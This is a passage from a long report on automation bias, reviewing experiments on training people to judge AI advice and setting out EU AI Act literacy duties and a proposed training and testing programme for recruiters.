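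5. She works out what she overlooked and handles the next similar case differently.

Writing the prediction down matters because almost any mistake looks obvious afterwards. Learning the right answer matters even more, but most workplaces can't provide it.

### Why practice needs the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn about an AI adviser with and without feedback. In their largest experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. The adviser was right about the first four for some students and wrong about all four for the others. The fifth was always a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

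Half the students, chosen at random, learned the right answer after each question. Some discussed the questions with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many accepted the wrong answer to the fifth question.

| Earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four right answers, in conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Four wrong answers, in conversation | 21% | 48% |
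| Four right answers, as hints | 25% | 19% |
| Four wrong answers, as hints | 6% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they learned to discount an adviser that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the unreliable adviser was at least as persuasive as the reliable one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

But feedback also seems to have made students more likely to follow the reliable adviser the one time it was wrong. Those who received feedback had correctly learned that it was usually right, and 67% of them followed its wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. With about 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Four rounds of feedback had taught students how far to trust the adviser overall, which is different from recognising a bad answer.

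Knowing the subject helps with that. Across two earlier experiments in the same paper, on questions where students felt confident, the adviser's first argument persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right.

A survey cited in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) found that only 6 of 124 studies of decisions made with AI told participants how their decisions had turned out. Many experiments on reliance therefore show how people behave before they have had any chance to learn about the system. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment without feedback, found no overall learning as participants saw more recommendations, so more exposure alone may not change much.

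Decision makers have much the same problem at work. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes often arrive late and have several causes. A new employee may do badly because of a poor manager, in which case her performance is weak evidence about the tool that recommended her.

A recruiter also sees only some of the outcomes. Suppose a tool recommends 20 of 100 applicants, the company hires all 20, and five do badly. The recruiter learns about those five. If the tool also passed over ten people who would have done well, she learns about none of them, even if nearly all ten belong to the same ethnic group. Years of experience could teach her to spot overrated candidates but not underrated ones.

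### A two-hour workshop in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a workshop built around predicting and judging an AI's answers. Pupils aged 13 to 15 first learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Small groups then received a task and a chatbot prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

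Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
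| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group was clearly more reluctant than the other group to use poor prompts, but not reliably more reluctant to use good ones. This looks like the selective caution that the Estonian pupils who read a text about ChatGPT did not show. The evidence that the workshop group was better at telling good prompts from poor ones is weaker. Its average d′, which measures this ability, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15).

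Pupils' responses to a problem changed more. After accepting a poor prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often as those who had not. Pupils who had not attended also tended to get lower marks when they replaced a good prompt with their own, while workshop pupils did not. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the training made pupils more likely to act on the problems they noticed.

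Neither pupils' self-ratings about AI nor their self-ratings about how they monitor their own thinking robustly predicted their behaviour or their scores. The correlations with final scores were 0.01 and 0.04.

The study has several weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability or teachers. The statistical tests treated pupils as independent of their classmates, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Roughly a quarter of the pupils trained (27) attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less motivated than the rest, their absence made the workshop look better. The researchers also excluded 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems.

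The task also differed greatly from a hiring decision. Pupils could find the fault in a prompt by comparing it with the exercise sheet, but a recruiter often has nothing similar to check a recommendation against.

Training can also improve how accurately people judge their own performance without improving their decisions. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, some of them after a tutorial. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the average error in those judgements by about a third. But it had no clear effect on accuracy when the advice was wrong (an estimated change of −1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from −9 to +6).

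### Doctors with twenty hours of training

A longer course might do more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

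The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received recommendations without errors, while the rest received ones in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which doctors had seen errors, marked the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

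Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large.

The trial shows that doctors with twenty hours of teaching still made worse diagnoses when the advice contained planted errors. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because no untrained doctors took part. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, compared with the trained doctors' 14, the course prevented much of the damage. If they would have lost only 5, it made things worse. To find out, researchers would have to give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of flawed and error-free advice.

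The study also had no group working without AI. The comparison group received correct advice on all six cases, so some of the 14-point difference may come from lacking good advice, not only from being misled by bad advice. The doctors given flawed recommendations may still have done better than they would have alone.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a companion trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, 58 of whom completed it. After AI training, half could consult a language model alongside their usual resources and half could not. Those with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

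This large benefit came from access to the model. Both groups had received the training, so the trial can't support the researchers' conclusion that AI education is critical, though that conclusion may be sensible.

The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors may have rejected good advice or asked questions that produced poorer answers. Even so, always deferring to the model would have led to worse results in some cases. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that it seemed to have missed. A better course would have to help doctors keep their advantage in those cases while accepting more help in the others.

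Doctors trained to use AI may benefit from more information about each recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 such doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

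The trial tested the general figure and the traffic lights together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic lights seem more likely to have helped, because the general figure is the same for good and bad recommendations. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect these more easily than mistakes that language models share. A traffic light based on three models with the same bias against a group of patients would still show green for a recommendation with that bias.

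Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they apparently noticed its influence but couldn't tell whether it had helped. Every student received the lecture, so the study can't show what the teaching added.

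### Practising on a system that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a study of this kind of training. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had already spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults without the aid.

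The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for about half of the 23 students in the analysis. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and after each practice unit an experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to raise the alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the next missed alarm, the two groups were almost equal (22% and 18% missed the fault), because the first group had now experienced a failure too.

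At the end of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students followed. The training made no difference. It had taught students to watch for faults when the alarm was silent, but they trusted the diagnoses as much as before. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor more closely when the alarm was silent.

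A hiring tool can recommend an unsuitable applicant, which resembles a wrong diagnosis, or leave out a good one, which resembles a missed alarm. If the spacecraft result carries over to recruitment, practice with unsuitable recommendations won't teach recruiters to look for good applicants the tool left out. Practice with ordinary errors may not prepare them for group bias either, so group bias needs its own exercises. At work, recruiters learn mostly about unsuitable hires, so they need more practice in looking for the applicants left out.

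In a larger experiment, seeing an aid fail early did make students less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students used a similar aid after learning to diagnose faults themselves. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

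After the early failure, students' trust ratings fell and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout the session, though, these students kept checking more thoroughly than those who had seen no failure, looking at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92%. A trainer who asked only about trust at the end could have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

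Checking did not always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a caseworker opened every document in a file therefore doesn't prove that she took in their contents.

These results are more hopeful than the conclusion of a well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students who had experienced failures still accepted wrong advice. Conditions in both experiments were also favourable, because the students knew how to find the right answer themselves. In the larger experiment, they had to pass a test of this before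 taking part.

### Teaching people where a tool is weak

Practice cases chosen at random may miss an AI tool's most important weaknesses. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposed an onboarding phase in which people practise on examples chosen to show when to rely on the tool.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for those examples. They first recorded what people decided alone and when they chose to use the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing their habits. A language model described each group in words, and the algorithm improved the description by comparing it with cases inside and outside the group.

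The gain from a rule is the number of mistakes people make with their usual habits minus the number they would make by following the rule. Suppose people looking for traffic lights make 50 mistakes in 200 night-time images, partly because they distrust the AI, which makes only 30. A rule to follow the AI at night would prevent 20 mistakes. In another group of images, the best rule might be to ignore the AI.

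On a real traffic-light task with blurred or noisy images, onboarding raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, onboarding had no effect, and showing people recommendations about when to use the AI without onboarding made their performance worse. Perhaps people can recognise the kinds of images an AI tends to get wrong more easily than the kinds of questions a language model tends to get wrong, but the experiments did not test this.

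The descriptions were meant to solve a problem from the team's earlier work, in which participants had to describe the AI's strong and weak areas themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. Many people had evidently learned the wrong lesson from practice alone. A trainer could check for this by asking recruiters to write down where they think the tool fails before they go back to work.

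Later research supports combining this kind of instruction with feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations of an AI's advice improved joint performance mainly when people also learned the outcomes. People can use the outcomes to check whether what an explanation taught them to look for is useful.

### What people learn and keep at work

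There is little evidence on how long the effects of this teaching last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the longest spacecraft session in the larger experiment ran for two hours, so neither result is much help in predicting how a recruiter would do six months after a course.

Studies of working clinicians cover longer periods, but most follow experience with a tool rather than test a course. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool alerted clinicians to possible mistakes during real consultations. The rate of common mistakes that clinicians made before seeing any alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study among those with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. The alerts seem to have worked as feedback on the clinicians' own decisions.

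A clinician who adjusts to such a tool's alerts could pick up its mistakes too, much as people in the tissue experiments kept making an AI's error after they stopped using the AI. She would need feedback from patients' outcomes or from other doctors to discover these mistakes.

Experience may also help people cope when an AI gives no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied a system that withheld uncertain predictions and left those decisions to clinicians. Withholding predictions harmed the decisions of clinicians who had not used AI before, but not those of experienced users. The experienced users may have understood AI's weaknesses better, or they may have differed in other ways.

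*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system over twelve years, covering 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after the AI was introduced, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and the pattern of disagreement changed substantially afterwards. This shows that people's reliance on a tool changes after they start using it, but not that the radiologists became better calibrated, which would require knowing who was right in each disagreement.

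A lesson can also become outdated. In one of the experiments that Liu reanalysed, people made chess decisions with an AI whose advice was right 80% of the time for 20 rounds and 20% of the time for the next ten. Their final choices were good 70% of the time just before the change, 21% in the five rounds after it and 33% in the last five. Their choices before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way, so the decline came from relying on the AI. They adapted slowly, and a recruiter whose tool changes in an update may have much less feedback to learn from.

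### When mistakes become rare

The more reliable a tool is, the less practice people get in catching its mistakes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people find it hard to watch for rare, unpredictable events over long periods, and that operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the possibility of errors.

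The spacecraft experiment gives a small reason for caution about this, because students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the final wrong one than students who had seen five. But seeing 20 correct diagnoses in one session is very different from getting good recommendations for a year.

Ordinary practice is also inefficient when mistakes are rare. If a tool is wrong 20% of the time, a recruiter who reviews 20 random cases will almost certainly see a mistake. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. She would need to review 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and it might not be the kind that matters most.

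The onboarding algorithm could also miss a serious failure that affects very few applicants, because each group of cases had to contain a minimum share of the data. Mozannar and colleagues set this minimum so that the lessons would be useful.

Trainers can get round this by planting extra mistakes in practice cases, but people may then expect too many at work. Suppose a recruiter practises on cases where half the advice is wrong. She reaches a d′ of 1.5 and ends up accepting 77% of the right advice and 23% of the wrong advice. If she then returns to a tool that is right 98% of the time and keeps the same threshold, she will catch about 15 of the 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations but also reject about 222 good ones.

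If she overrides every recommendation she suspects, she does far worse than someone who accepts everything. If she instead spends five more minutes on each of those files, the checks take about 20 hours, most of it spent on good recommendations, and give her a chance to correct 15 mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes would do and whether five minutes is enough to find them.

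## What a training programme should contain and how to test it

Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to support their staff's AI literacy, but they can decide almost all of the training's content themselves.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers organisations outside the EU whose AI systems produce output for use there. The table summarises three of its articles as they stand in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work.

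| Article | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in its present form since 27 July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
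| 26, duties of deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, weakened Article 4. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now must support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Under both versions, organisations must consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

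The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) says that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes the new duty as an "obligation of means". Employers have to make a reasonable effort, but they don't have to show that it improves anyone's decisions.

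Authorities can still enforce Article 4. According to European Commission guidance quoted by 9am.works (2026), national authorities would start doing so on 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26 but not for breaching Article 4, so the penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends on national rules.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain sensitive fields, including employment, as Tech Jack Solutions notes. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

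If a private employer's system was already in use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### The trouble with writing automation bias into law

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They found no explanation for this in its legislative history. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite problem.

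This gives providers a reason to make overseers doubt the system, for example by adding notices that its output may be unreliable. Overseers might then reject more good advice, which would harm the employer and the people affected by their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this because they preferred some human error to a transfer of power to machines. That preference is defensible, but a provider could satisfy it by making overseers more suspicious without making them any better at telling good advice from bad.

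Article 14 also requires awareness of automation bias, but does not expressly require reducing it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures should reduce over-reliance, because the same article requires oversight to be effective. They therefore reject the reading that a provider needs only an on-screen notice. Trials of warnings give them some support, since a general warning clearly helped in one experiment but not in a near-repeat of it.

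Laux and Ruschemeier's most practical objection is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. The employer controls the workload, the time for each case and the training, all of which can also cause automation bias. They argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that employers share the duty as far as they control the causes.

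Proving a breach would be difficult. A single wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the AI. Experts could look for signs of inattention, such as a series of approvals a few seconds apart.

When judging whether a decision was unfair, people may not even agree on the right outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider considers its hiring tool fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably doubt that the result shows unfairness. EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed threshold.

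### What official guidance asks for

*AI literacy*, guidance on the amended Article 4 from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that employers identify what their staff need, design suitable measures, and then keep records, evaluate and update. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the technology, risks and law of the systems in use, and ending with training for particular roles.

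The guidance recommends checking whether the training has met its objectives, but lets employers set those objectives. It doesn't recommend testing whether staff follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it doesn't mention group bias in either direction. An employer could record that 200 recruiters attended a three-hour course, find that they could all define machine learning, and reasonably believe it had followed the guidance.

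The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, which predates the amendment, warns that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". This rules out the weakest kind of training but does not explain how to recognise good training. The Commission also keeps a collection of organisations' literacy practices, according to its page *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

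The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch on human oversight comes closer to recommending calibration, although it isn't a literacy framework. It defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm, promoting fairness and improving decisions. By that standard, a reviewer who approves everything is ineffective, however much training she has had.

More guidance should follow, because the amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives. The preamble suggests drawing on two existing frameworks, one for citizens in general and one for schools. Recruiters will need more specific training, including practice with bias that goes against the stereotype.

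### Why facts about AI performance date quickly

Courses often include a list of things AI does well or badly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why such lists are unreliable. The Google researchers collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a photograph have no steam rising from them. They wrote the starting questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

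In the results published in November, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A slide from June saying that "AI can't count the mugs" would have been wrong about these models most of the time. This shows how quickly a general statement about "AI" can mislead people about the particular system they use. It doesn't measure five months' progress, because some models could probably answer many of the questions in June.

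A slide saying "AI can now do this" would also mislead. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the five best averaged only 86%. Even a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points across the 18 models, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

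None of these questions involved hiring, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so the 86% figure can't be used to estimate how often a recruitment tool is right. But an employer can use the same method by running the same résumé through its tool five times, and then again with the sections in a different order. If the recommendation changes, recruiters should know that it partly depends on luck.

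### A programme for recruiters

The table sets out a possible programme. "Tested" means researchers have tried this kind of teaching in an experiment, and "inferred" means the teaching is based on experiments on the problem it addresses. None of the evidence for the tested parts comes from a trial with working recruiters.

| Module | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's strengths and failures | Similar lessons improved decisions about images but not exam questions | Tested, with mixed results |
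| Judging before seeing advice | It reveals how advice changes a person's choices | Inferred as a way to measure influence, untested as training |
| Practice with feedback | Students who had experienced missed alarms caught far more of them later | Tested on other tasks |
| Bias in both directions, and none | People underestimated an unfamiliar bias in human pay decisions | Inferred |
| Rules for overriding | Professionals complained that they had no clear guidance | Untested |

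The first module covers what the tool does well and badly on the recruiters' own task. Suppose the employer takes 100 old applications, asks three experienced recruiters to agree which ones deserved an interview, and finds that the tool judged 85 correctly. Its true accuracy on similar applications could be from about 77% to 91%. The 15 errors are more useful for teaching than the percentage, because the misjudged applications may have something in common, such as foreign qualifications or career breaks.

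Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the systems are, the known circumstances that affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the systems perform for specific groups. The employer should still test the tool itself, since its applicants and prompts may differ from the provider's. Every figure in the course needs a date and a version number, and the employer should repeat the test after each major update. Before the module ends, recruiters should write down where they think the tool fails, so that the trainer can correct any misunderstandings.

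In the second module, recruiters choose applicants before they open the tool's recommendations, then look at how often the advice changed their minds and in whose favour. Doing this for every vacancy would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save, so the software could hide its advice until the recruiter has chosen for a random fifth of vacancies. Twenty recruiters who each fill five vacancies a month would then produce 20 before-and-after comparisons a month. The software should pick the vacancies, because recruiters might otherwise choose the easy ones.

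The third module is practice on cases with known answers. The cases need to include both suitable applicants the tool left out and unsuitable ones it recommended. Practice on one kind of error may not help with another, as the spacecraft students who learned to catch missed alarms became no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Feedback should point to the detail in the file that revealed the mistake, because a recruiter who learns only that she was wrong may become more suspicious in general.

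Practice needs more mistakes than the tool really makes, or recruiters would see too few. Because this can make them too suspicious of the tool, a final round should use the real rate, which for the tool in the example means about six mistakes in 40 cases. Recruiters can then count how many good recommendations they rejected for each mistake they caught. Whether this final round corrects the suspicion is untested.

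The fourth module uses sets of cases to teach recruiters to recognise group bias. Each set could contain 30 vacancies, and for each vacancy the tool picks one of two equally qualified applicants from different groups. Thirty vacancies are about enough to detect a tool that picks the same group three-quarters of the time. They keep a tally and report whether the tool favours the first group, the second or neither.

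For both well-paid and low-paid jobs, some sets should favour White applicants and others Black applicants. Other sets could involve age, caste, dialect or something with no social meaning, such as the first letter of a surname.

About half the sets should be fair. If every set were biased, a recruiter could get full marks by always reporting bias, and might do the same at work. Some of the fair sets should split unevenly, because a fair tool choosing at random would split 30 vacancies 17 to 13, or more unevenly, about 58% of the time. Recruiters who have seen several such splits may be less likely to mistake a fair tool for a biased one.

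The fifth module gives recruiters rules for overriding the tool, which they practise on the cases from earlier modules:

1. Override a recommendation when something in the file that matters for the job contradicts it, and write down what that is.
2. Look again at any applicant you would have chosen but the tool left out.
3. Don't use the recommendation to choose between equally qualified applicants. Interview them all, or draw lots.
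4. If you suspect a group bias, report it to whoever keeps the employer's tally. Don't quietly make up for it by favouring the other group.

Drawing lots would have removed most of the AI's influence in the American résumé experiment by giving every qualified applicant the same chance of an interview. The fourth rule matters because a recruiter who compensates for bias on her own might be wrong about its direction, and her colleagues would keep using a biased tool.

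Managers should also review a sample of overrides. If fewer than half of a recruiter's overrides correct an error, she should usually override less. But if her manager makes her explain every override as a delay, she'll soon stop overriding, whatever the course taught her. Article 26 requires authority and support as well as training.

An employer also has a legal reason to care whether recruiters use their power to override. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if an employee could decide otherwise. If it did, data protection law could treat the score as an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a decision counts as human.

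### How to test the programme

A proper test would randomly assign teams of recruiters to either the programme or an ordinary AI course of the same length, perhaps one that covers the basics, risks and law as the German guidance suggests. The comparison would show whether the practice adds anything. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals because colleagues who sit together will share what they have learned.

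After the course, each recruiter judges 40 invented applications with the tool's advice in view. The advice is right for 28, recommends an unsuitable applicant in six, and rejects a suitable one in the other six. Each recruiter also judges ten applications without advice, to measure how well the group does alone. Recruiters are not asked to judge every application before seeing the advice, because that is one of the programme's exercises and the comparison group would then be doing it too.

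Experienced recruiters should agree on the right answers in advance, without seeing the AI's advice. Dropping the applications they disagree about makes the scoring fair but also makes the test easier than real work. Nobody should plant bad advice in real vacancies, because applicants would lose interviews.

The recruiters then fill 12 invented vacancies, each with two White and two Black applicants who are equally qualified, and one unqualified applicant. They choose two people for each vacancy, so that an even split is possible. The tool favours White applicants in four vacancies, Black applicants in four and neither in the other four. Each kind of advice appears equally often for high-status and low-status jobs. At the pace of real screening, the whole test takes just over an hour and a half.

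This design fills a gap in the résumé-screening experiment, where no participant saw both congruent and incongruent bias. The even-handed vacancies also help explain any change. The table shows invented results for high-status jobs. Each figure is the selection rate of White applicants minus that of Black applicants, in percentage points.

| Recruiters | AI favours White applicants | AI is even-handed | AI favours Black applicants |
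|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary course | +40 | 0 | −40 |
| Learned to resist both biases | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| Learned to resist only the familiar bias | +15 | 0 | −40 |
| Changed their own preference | +15 | −25 | −65 |

The last three groups would get the same score on a test that used only advice favouring White applicants, although only one had learned what the course was meant to teach.

The test should include some cases with a type of job and a group of applicants that the training did not cover, because recruiters who practised on engineers' résumés may have learned only to recognise those particular résumés. The employer should repeat the test three months later with new cases, because a skill that fades within weeks would need regular refreshers.

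The number of recruiters needed depends on how large an effect the employer wants to detect. Suppose it hopes that the programme will reduce acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 30%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

1. If each recruiter judged a single piece of wrong advice, each group would need about 350 people. This comes from 7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1², where 7.85 reflects the two chosen risks.
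2. Each recruiter actually judges 12 pieces of wrong advice, but one person's answers resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number falls to about 95 per group.
3. Members of the same team also resemble each other. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1, it rises to about 130.
4. If a fifth of recruiters miss the test after three months, the employer has to start with about 165 per group, or 330 in all.

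The two correlations are guesses that a small pilot could improve. Few employers have 330 recruiters, but a trade association or a vendor with many customers could run the trial. An employer with 20 recruiters can still use the same cases for practice and feedback, as long as it doesn't treat the scores as proof that the course works.

The researchers should decide in advance which result would count as success, and then report all of these outcomes:

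- the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that recruiters accepted, along with d′ and c
- how often they missed each kind of mistake
- the gap in selection rates under each kind of advice, separately for high-status and low-status jobs
- how often they reported a bias when there was one and when there wasn't
- their accuracy compared with the tool alone and with recruiters working without it
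- the time they took, and how many dropped out of each group

Self-ratings can go in an appendix. If recruiters reject more correct advice after training, that should count against the programme, even if they also reject more wrong advice.

A trial like this would come close to what Laux and Ruschemeier call a possible "gold standard", in which each oversight arrangement is tested experimentally for automation bias. They expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require such tests because of the cost. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest technical standards that refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of known causes and remedies.

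### Should the effort go into the systems instead?

There is a good argument for spending the money on auditing and redesigning AI systems instead. Suppose a tool's advice adds 20 percentage points to the gap between two groups. A very successful course might halve the tool's influence, leaving 10 of those points. Correcting the tool would remove all 20, even for new recruiters who have had no training. An automated audit can also test for bias overnight by swapping the names on thousands of résumés, while a recruiter working alone might need years to notice a moderate bias.

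Many causes of over-reliance are also beyond a recruiter's control. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, the complexity of the task, the interface and the social environment, among others. If a recruiter has one minute for each résumé, giving her three minutes may do more good than teaching her about automation bias. Training could even make matters worse for her if her employer uses it as an excuse to blame her for missing a bias that the vendor should have found.

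Decision makers still need training when their tools have been audited and redesigned. An audit result holds for one model with one prompt, and employers and vendors change both. It also describes the tool's average behaviour, so the recruiter can't tell from it whether the recommendation in front of her is wrong. And people can still discriminate when the tool is fair, as the German professionals did.

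Redesigns also need testing on people, because a plausible change, such as highlighting the words that influenced an AI, may not make anyone's decisions more accurate.

Employers should put auditing first for group bias, because few recruiters see enough cases to detect it on their own. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A recruiter who fills five vacancies a month would fill only 30 in that time, so employers should keep their pooled tallies for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

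The Digital Omnibus makes some of this work easier by adding Article 4a, which lets employers process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. An employer should therefore test the tool with invented résumés first, and use applicants' own data only for biases that the invented résumés can't reveal. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

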